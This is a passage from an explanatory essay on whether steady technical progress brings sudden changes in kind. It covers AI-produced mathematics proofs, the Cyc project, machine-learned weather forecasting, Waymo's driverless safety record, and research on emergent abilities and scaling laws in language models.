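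Trying many different problems mattered more, because nobody had to know in advance which of the 4,000 were within reach. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each October result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 counting failures, which is still very cheap for research. OpenAI's $2,000 for its ten August results leaves out failed attempts. Understanding AI guesses that OpenAI solved at most 1–5% of the problems it tried, in which case the true cost was at least 20 times as high.

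By October, outsiders could do the same. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes pasting an open problem into a public model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. The time needed for an attempt had been another barrier. When each attempt took an expert months, most lesser-known problems got very few.

### Scaling and new methods

Todd names four drivers of recent AI progress. All four contributed to progress in mathematics, as did formal proof. Most of these began as changes in method that companies could later scale.

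| Ingredient | What was new | What companies could then increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | little since about 2020 | model size, data and computing power |
| Reinforcement learning | rewarding a model for answers that prove correct | the number and difficulty of practice problems |
| Longer reasoning | working through a problem at length before answering | the length of the working |
| Agents | using tools, checking results and dividing up work | the number of agents and their running time |
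| Formal proof | writing arguments that a program can check | the length of proof that people can trust |

Minerva reached 50% on MATH mostly through scaling and data, since it was an existing large model trained on more mathematical text. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought a sharper change. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its new o1 model averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the American Olympiad team. Its previous model, GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, had averaged 12%.

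Someone who said in 2021 that larger models alone would not reach research mathematics may have been right, because nobody tried it with larger models alone. But they would have been wrong to conclude that language models were decades away from research mathematics. The same companies added the new methods within a few years, and a forecaster who extrapolated the test scores would have included the effect of these methods without having to predict any of them.

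Outsiders can't yet tell how much each of these ingredients contributed to the 2026 gains. OpenAI produced its October results with an unreleased model and published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. One agent and one prompt were usually enough, so most of the improvement probably came from how OpenAI trained the model, and less from the software around it. The Riemann proof was produced differently. Torres cites a *Quanta* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts.

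How much credit AI deserves also depends partly on the definition used. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It declined to count one solution because an author thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Most of the October results would probably meet that standard, but Navier–Stokes and Riemann are harder to classify.

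### What the results do not measure

People posed nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026, so scores on a list of problems don't measure whether AI can find questions worth asking. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their field and decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas behind them. Understanding the Riemann proof could take a long time, because Alpöge released it without a readable paper. Lean checks have verified the proof, but mathematicians still have to work out why the theorem is true.

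Many mathematicians regard that understanding as the point of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become better than people at mathematics. Litt presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction.

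Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, and later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write one. Thousands of pages of machine proofs could have the same effect on a larger scale. But people learned from the unit distance counterexample, and within a week had used its central technique to disprove another major conjecture.

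## Where did steady improvement bring no change in kind, and what set those cases apart?

All five fields described so far crossed at least one important threshold, so studying only them would make a change in kind seem like the usual result of steady progress. By contrast, Cyc, a project to write down common sense for computers, grew for forty years and never reached the threshold its founder predicted. Weather forecasts improved over the same period without any single moment of change. Driverless cars did cross a threshold, but years late and only on some roads.

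### Cyc

Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of giving a computer a "universal encyclopedia", but in 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat set out to build one. Lenat's earlier programs had made promising discoveries in mathematics and helped win a fleet-design game, but each eventually stopped producing new discoveries. Lenat blamed a lack of common sense. Unlike people, the programs had no knowledge outside their subjects from which to draw analogies.

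Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, and its programs drew conclusions from them. Examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

The predicted threshold came from a chicken-and-egg problem. A program needs common sense to understand a text, and it needs to understand texts to acquire common sense cheaply. Lenat's way out was to enter about a million facts by hand. They would form a "critical mass", after which Cyc would learn by reading and later by running its own experiments. The forecast kept moving:

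| Year | Facts and rules in Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 1 million | Cyc would be ready to learn by itself by 1995 |
| 1995 | about 1 million, after a rewrite | it would learn by reading within about ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person knows |
| 2016 | not stated | general knowledge largely complete, specialist subjects left to add |

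In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

These totals allow a rough test of the prediction. If Cyc had been getting better at learning, each staff member should have added more and more facts per year. Up to 1995, about 100 person-years produced a million entries, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 1,900 person-years produced about 29 million, or 15,000 per person-year. The cost per entry fell from around $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015, but many of the later entries were probably business rules that customers had already written down. A sevenfold drop in cost over several decades looks like an ordinary learning curve.

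A physical critical mass is easier to predict than the one Lenat expected for Cyc. In 1941 and 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a chain reaction, measured how many new neutrons each neutron produced, and used the results to plan a pile that would work. The equivalent measurement for Cyc would have been the number of facts it could learn unaided for each fact its staff entered. Lenat relied instead on estimates of how much a person knows, such as Marvin Minsky's guess of four new concepts per waking hour until the age of 21.

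Cyc could never read well enough to acquire knowledge on its own. Its programs could turn logic into stiff English, but turning ordinary English into logic was much harder. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that staff at a company selling Cyc's services to hospitals and banks still interviewed experts and entered what they learned.

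Adding facts also slowed Cyc's reasoning. The staff built over a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs, and in 2010 they switched off the most general one because Cyc ran faster without it. Facts needed exceptions that nobody had thought of. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting, because someone had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but no one had entered the fact that a melted statue is no longer a statue.

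Outsiders could hardly tell how well any of this worked, because Cyc was never run on public tests. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls the project "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

Around 1990 Lenat's team thought that a million entries covered 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc would need 10–50%, which implies 100 to 500 million entries. Nobody has tried that many, so a defender could argue that Cyc never reached the real threshold. But the number of entries per person-year gives little reason to expect a different result at 100 million, and the defender's claim is hard to refute at any size if the threshold can move from one million entries to 500 million.

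Lenat was right that understanding language takes common sense, but wrong about where a machine could get it. The 1995 paper argued that statistics about which words occur together could not settle the meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, "The box is in the pen". Language models later learned much of the necessary knowledge from text. Cyc's main metric kept rising while language models did most of what Lenat had wanted.

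### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from measurements of the current weather, and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. Since about 1980, the best forecasts have stayed useful about one day further ahead each decade, so a five-day forecast around 2020 was about as accurate as a one-day forecast in 1980.

Forecasters often measure accuracy by how well a forecast predicts departures from the average for the time of year. If f is the forecast value at each place, o the observed value and c the long-run average, the score is the correlation

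A = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √(Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no skill scores about 0. By convention, a forecast of large weather systems stops being useful when the score drops below 0.6.

The steady pace has a fairly simple explanation. Errors in the starting measurements grow as the forecast runs, doubling roughly every two days. Let e₀ be the starting error, E the largest error that users can tolerate and d the doubling time. The forecast then stays useful for

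T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

Each halving of the starting error therefore adds the same two days. Ignoring faults in the model itself, a gain of one day per decade requires the starting error to fall by about 30% per decade, and better satellites, computers and methods can deliver that without any breakthrough. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in the 1960s that errors in the smallest features grow fastest, so each halving eventually adds less time. Most estimates put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

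Better weather forecasts have brought large benefits. A three-day forecast of a hurricane's path is now more accurate than a one-day forecast was around 1980, which gives a city two more days to evacuate. But people need different amounts of warning. A fishing crew may need one day, and a grid operator planning supplies may need seven. Each decade of progress therefore made forecasts good enough for a few more uses, and no single year marked a change in kind.

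Machine learning has since changed how forecasters produce forecasts more than what people can do with them. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from about four decades of weather data instead of calculating from physics. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' leading physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre put its own machine-learned model into regular service in February 2025, alongside the physics-based one. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed that December with a model that uses about 0.3% of the computing its conventional equivalent needs.

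NOAA also reported that a set of machine-learned forecasts, run together to show the range of possible outcomes, stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional set. At a rate of one day gained per decade, that is seven and a half to ten years of progress at once, close to AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. However, the comparison overstates the advance, because NOAA's conventional forecasts had trailed the European ones. NOAA's new single-forecast model was also worse at predicting how strong hurricanes would become. These models still mostly start from, and learned from, weather maps that physics-based models helped to make.

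The clearest change in kind is that more people can make a global forecast, because it no longer takes a supercomputer. A few new uses are also appearing. In 2025 India's government sent about 38 million farmers machine-learning forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead, when many were deciding what to plant. For most people, though, the change has been another modest improvement in the forecast.

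### Driverless cars

Good demonstrations of driverless cars came early. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a desert race in which the best car covered seven miles. A year later, five cars finished a 132-mile course. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel.

Developers then missed a series of dates they had set or predicted for self-driving cars. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. That December Elon Musk expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves completely in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service using cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. In 2019 Musk expected over a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

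A flawless demonstration requires far less reliability than a taxi service. In 2015, Google's test drivers in California took control about once every 1,200 miles, so more than 99% of ten-mile demonstrations would have gone without the driver taking control. Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles on the kind of city streets where Waymo (the company that Google's project became) now operates. That distance is nearly 4,000 times the 1,200 miles between the test drivers' interventions, or 12 doublings.

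The distance self-driving cars travelled between human takeovers nearly doubled every year, reaching about 30,000 miles in 2020. At that rate it would have reached 4.8 million miles around 2028. The metric overstated how much the cars still had to improve, because most takeovers would not have ended in an injury, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Even so, a forecaster using this trend in 2016 would have been far more cautious than the people running the companies.

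Most of the remaining work on driverless cars involved situations that any one driver rarely meets, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or roadworks that contradict the map. No one can list them all in advance, and a large fleet meets some of them every day. Mistakes also had serious consequences. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later sold its driverless unit. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless company, dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors closed the taxi project the next year.

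Safety also took a long time to measure. If a fleet drives M million miles without a serious-injury crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/M per million miles. To show that it beats the human rate of 0.21, a fleet would have to drive more than 14 million miles without such a crash. Google's cars took six years to drive their first million miles. Waymo later reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, fast enough to cover the required distance in less than a month.

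#### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. They doubled about every five months, and the article projected a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued. *Fortune* put the figure at just over half a million in November 2026, so the next doubling took about a year and a half. That is roughly 70,000 rides a day, compared with more than 30 million a day worldwide for Uber's drivers.

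The safety figures are much more impressive. Waymo compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with what human drivers would be expected to have on the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| With an injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
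| With an injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but the obvious objections would not eliminate such a large difference. Three serious crashes is a small number, yet even allowing for chance, the true reduction should lie between about 85% and 99%. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo increased the human figure to allow for the 32% that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The results have also held up as the service grew. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which a journal accepted, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93% now.

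The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction area on Route 101, and that there had been a separate incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. The order applied only to California, despite the headline, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere.

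It was the second halt of the year. The state had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). Neither measure fixed the problem. Freeway rides had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), and service on city streets continued.

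On the streets of certain cities, Waymo has therefore crossed both a use threshold, because people can rely on a car with no driver, and an overtaking threshold, because that car injures fewer people than human drivers do. This happened several years later than the companies had promised and does not yet extend to freeways or to most of the world's roads. Counting driverless cars as a failure would now be wrong, though it was reasonable around 2020, when many people did.

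### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of threshold | Trend | Method change | Cost of an error | Feedback | Is the metric close to the use? | Gate remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | overtaking | smooth | came after the crossing | a lost game | fast, almost free | very | none |
| Speech recognition | many uses | mostly smooth, with a plateau | ended the plateau | usually small | fast once people have transcribed the speech | partly | noise, accents |
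| Translation | many uses, then overtaking | probably smooth | several | small, except in texts such as contracts | slow, needs skilled judges | partly | rare serious mistakes |
| Protein structure | use | jump in 2020 | decisive | a wasted experiment | slow, but with a large archive | very, for shapes | binding, moving shapes |
| Mathematics | new ability | jump in open problems solved | several | a discarded proof | fast when a program can check it | partly | human understanding |
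| Cyc | new ability, never reached | steady growth in size | none that mattered | usually small | slow, no public test | hardly | reading |
| Weather | many uses | smooth | since 2023 | small to very large | within days, free | fairly | none for most uses |
| Driverless cars | use and overtaking, in some cities | fairly smooth | gradual | injury or death | slow until the fleet was large | partly | freeways, new places |

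Whether progress was steady or sudden explains little about which cases brought a change in kind. Computer chess ratings and weather forecasts both improved steadily, but only chess computers clearly overtook humans. A sudden jump doesn't guarantee such a change either, since the *Great Eastern* was far larger than earlier ships but changed very little.

New methods were essential in protein structure prediction and mathematics, and they restarted progress in speech recognition. Cyc kept its basic approach of hand-written logic and fell far short of its goal. Chess and weather forecasting are evidence against method change as the distinguishing factor. Chess engines passed the best players more than a decade before neural networks took over evaluating positions, and a very different method of weather forecasting has so far given most users only somewhat better forecasts.

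The danger of mistakes explains much of why driverless cars took so long, but Cyc failed even though its mistakes did little harm. The harm an error can do matters mainly in comparison with what people would otherwise use. A bad hurricane forecast can lead to many deaths, yet people used forecasts long before they were good, because they had no better source and could allow for the uncertainty. A taxi passenger can already ride with a fairly safe human driver, so a driverless car has to be very good before anyone should accept it.

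*Speed and price of feedback.* Chess programmers could play thousands of games overnight, and a program can check a formal proof without help. Cyc's staff had no comparable test, and driverless cars needed millions of miles of test driving. Weather doesn't fit this pattern. Forecasters find out within days whether they were right, at thousands of places and at no extra cost, yet they extended their forecasts by only a day per decade. Protein structures are an exception in the opposite direction. Each new one takes months or years to measure, but half a century of existing measurements substituted for fast feedback.

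One possible factor is how closely the metric tracks the intended use. Lenat could count the facts in Cyc but could not measure how close it was to learning, whereas a chess rating measures the playing strength that decides a match. Mathematics is evidence against a close metric being a cause of crossings, because AI solved many open problems even though exam scores were a poor guide to them. A close metric helps forecasters see a crossing coming. It may also help engineers, but they can sometimes succeed without one.

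An unmet requirement, or gate, explains why good driving on most streets did not bring freeway service. In speech recognition, however, dictation and captions spread even though noise and unfamiliar accents remained obstacles. Gates are also too easy to find afterwards, because anything a failed project lacked can be called its gate, including Cyc's inability to read. The idea helps forecasters only if they can name the requirement and measure progress towards it beforehand, as people could with the range of aeroplanes.

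Judging by the table, another factor may be how widely people's requirements differ. Chess had one champion to beat, while weather forecasts, speech recognition and translation each served many purposes with different standards, and none of the three had a single date on which everything changed. Driverless cars are the exception, because their standard looks unusually sharp (a car either needs someone behind the wheel or doesn't), but the service still spread one city at a time over six years.

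### How little eight cases can prove

Of these explanations, fast feedback on a metric close to the actual use seems the most promising for whether a field reaches a fixed standard, and how widely requirements vary seems the most promising for whether the change looks sudden. Both are guesses that fit the cases, but eight cases can't do much to confirm them.

If we classify each case as a crossing or not, and assign each of the seven factors to cases by coin toss, there is about a 40% chance that at least one factor will match the outcomes, in either direction, with no more than one exception. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because many entries in the table are judgements made by someone who already knows how each case turned out. The cases are also not fully independent, since neural networks and cheaper computing contributed to most of them.

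Historians also write more often about successes, which distorts the sample. Imagine 100 technologies that improve steadily, of which ten bring a change in kind. If historians write about eight of those ten and only four of the other 90, two thirds of the recorded cases will be successes, though the true share is a tenth. Cyc left a long record because it was unusually ambitious and lasted forty years, but nobody writes the history of most projects that improve for a while and then close without bringing a change in kind.

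How rare these changes seem also depends on how hard people look for them. Grace at first thought that jumps in technological trends were rare, partly because many of the suggested examples turned out not to be jumps. Better suggestions and more systematic checks then revealed many more, some in trends where nobody had expected one. No one has made a comparable search for thresholds, which are harder to define than jumps.

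The outcomes in this table may also change. In 2019, it would have listed driverless cars as a disappointment, protein structure prediction as unfinished and research mathematics as out of reach.

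## Do new abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

Some abilities appear suddenly in a single training run, but across many runs, the chance that a model acquires one seems to rise more gradually with the model's size. Many of the sudden jumps that researchers reported in 2022 came partly from all-or-nothing scoring, and they disappear when a test gives partial credit. The loss, which is the number that developers reduce during training, falls smoothly.

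### Training loss

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p

If the model gives that token a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over a huge amount of text.

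Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The average loss L followed a simple formula, in which N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula for computing power has an exponent of 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

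Such a curve must eventually flatten, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes in the law a minimum loss that scaling cannot remove. It also warns that the slope can vary between experimental settings, so the law describes the range researchers have measured and may not hold outside it.

Forecasters could predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know which abilities it will have. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up a tiny part of that text. A model could go from failing at arithmetic to mastering it with almost no change in its loss.

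### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical case, researchers gave models of several sizes a few solved problems followed by a new one. Models up to a certain size did no better than guessing, and larger ones did much better.

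| Task | First model clearly above chance | Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
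| Telling which sense a word has in context (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the size needed.

The models measured were also far apart in size. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability that improved steadily between those sizes would look like a jump on a chart.

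Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems at around 68 billion parameters, but not in smaller versions. A researcher who tested the technique only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

### Did the scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right, so the chances of getting each token right multiply, as they do for the steps in a long chain.

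Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, with one token per digit. Suppose also that errors in different digits are independent, and that making the model ten times as large halves its loss on each digit.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average wrong digits per answer | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
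| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of a hundred questions. The share of completely correct answers barely changes between the first two models and then rises rapidly, but the number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start.

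In the first of three tests of this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The apparent jumps in ability disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than guessing would.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none if that option comes a close second. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, its jumps disappeared too.

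Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported any. Networks that got steadily better at recognising single handwritten characters seemed to improve suddenly when they were scored only on whether they classified several in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this effect. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave the right answers higher probability as model size increased, while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

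Users often need an answer that is entirely correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the score that matters in many practical and policy decisions is all-or-nothing. For the ten-digit task, Schaeffer's argument removes the new-ability threshold, because even the smallest model could do the task a little. The use threshold remains, because only the largest models gave answers that people could rely on.

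The argument still helps forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth score and calculate the all-or-nothing score from it. Schaeffer and colleagues limited their claim to previously published examples and did not say that language models can never have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or smaller ones that had trained for longer.

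On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be used for other companies' models.

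Du and colleagues also measured performance on the two sets of exam questions with smoother measures, including the probability the model gave to the right option, and still found the threshold. They did not report the same check for the mathematics problems. Those answers require several correct steps, so all-or-nothing scoring may explain the threshold in mathematics.

The multiple-choice format might explain the exam result in part, but not fully. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that MMLU scores jump once a model learns the format, which is not the same as learning history or law. But Du's models improved steadily on a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions were harder.

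A few thresholds come from a model's structure. Language models process text in a series of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task of looking up linked pieces of information that a model cannot solve if it has too few layers. Changing how the task is scored does not remove that limit. The task is artificial, though, and few everyday abilities have a known minimum number of layers.

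### How sudden learning can produce a smooth average

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed how abilities could appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. They suggested that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently needed skills first. If the k-th skill in this order is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss of a model that has learned the first n skills exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. This has the same form as the law that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

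To test the idea, they built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to discover which three digits in a string of zeros and ones mattered and determine whether their sum was odd or even. The subtasks followed the frequency rule with α at 0.4, so the first came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss across all the subtasks fell smoothly.

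This proves that loss can fall smoothly even when skills are learned suddenly, but not that language models learn this way. When Michaud and colleagues examined real language models on about 10 million tokens of text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens in this larger group takes several skills at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Gradual improvement on most tokens fits both accounts.

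The best evidence for abrupt learning comes from *induction heads*, a mechanism inside language models. They are a type of *attention head*, a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes the current one. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter".

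*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training, just as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. The shift did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it happened the same way in small models trained on different text.

Theory can predict some of the timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified version of the problem, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of text the model receives. If the text is twice as long, the head should therefore take about four times as long to form.

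### The role of chance

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size. A random number called the *seed* determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training examples. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

The models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so the exact-answer scoring had not created them.

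There was also a real minimum size. No run succeeded until models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer, and most runs failed until the models were larger than that. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have mistaken the larger size for the minimum.

Suppose that 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 70% do at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the ability only in the larger model, a 21% chance of seeing it in both, a 21% chance of seeing it in neither, and a 9% chance of seeing it only in the smaller one.

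Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of already trained language models. They replaced the final part of each model with random values and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the half-billion-parameter versions split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to give a valid answer, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around or above the level of guessing. The experiment shows that chance can matter in real language models, but mainly for learning an answer format, and only in models the researchers had deliberately damaged.

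#### Bringing out an ability early

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when an ability appears. It uses five sizes of Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

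One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between random seeds. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so the scoring method did not cause the jump.

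In an experiment published in June 2026, they then tried to bring the ability out early:

1. They found the first saved copy that gave the right answer, and the copy just before it.
2. They gave the later copy a prompt and recorded which tokens each attention head drew on.
3. They gave the earlier copy the same prompt and made one of its heads draw on the same tokens. They repeated this for every head and noted how much each raised the probability of the right answer.
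4. They chose the heads with the largest effects, up to 16 of them, and changed those together.

With these changes, the earlier copy gained most of the later one's ability. Its other parameters were unchanged, so it could already use the right information once its attention heads pointed to it. Researchers found similar effects in two other tasks: completing a pattern and working out which person in a sentence received something.

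The developers saved a copy of the model at least every 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step training run, so the ability appeared early by less than 1% of the run. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the abilities were simple. They say it is an open question whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

Further experiments with artificial tasks suggest why larger models learn such abilities sooner. In one task, small models had to find the few relevant cells in a long row. When the rows had 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned immediately when the researchers nudged their attention heads towards the right cells. Models with more heads learned better, possibly because each head searches for the right pattern separately.

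### What forecasters can predict

The loss is the easiest to forecast, as long as developers keep roughly the same training text and method. Scores on tests where models already do better than guessing are the next easiest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Even with an average error that small, the network could have badly missed a few jumps in scores.

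Forecasts for individual tests are less dependable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of formulas relating scale to test scores extrapolate reliably. It also cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently. That evidence need not contradict Du and colleagues, because they kept the training text and model design fixed, while competing companies change both.

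Companies also continue to train a model after it has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can raise scores substantially without changing the computing used for the first stage. A forecast based on the first stage's loss alone would have missed much of the gain in mathematics from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

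#### Abilities that no model has yet

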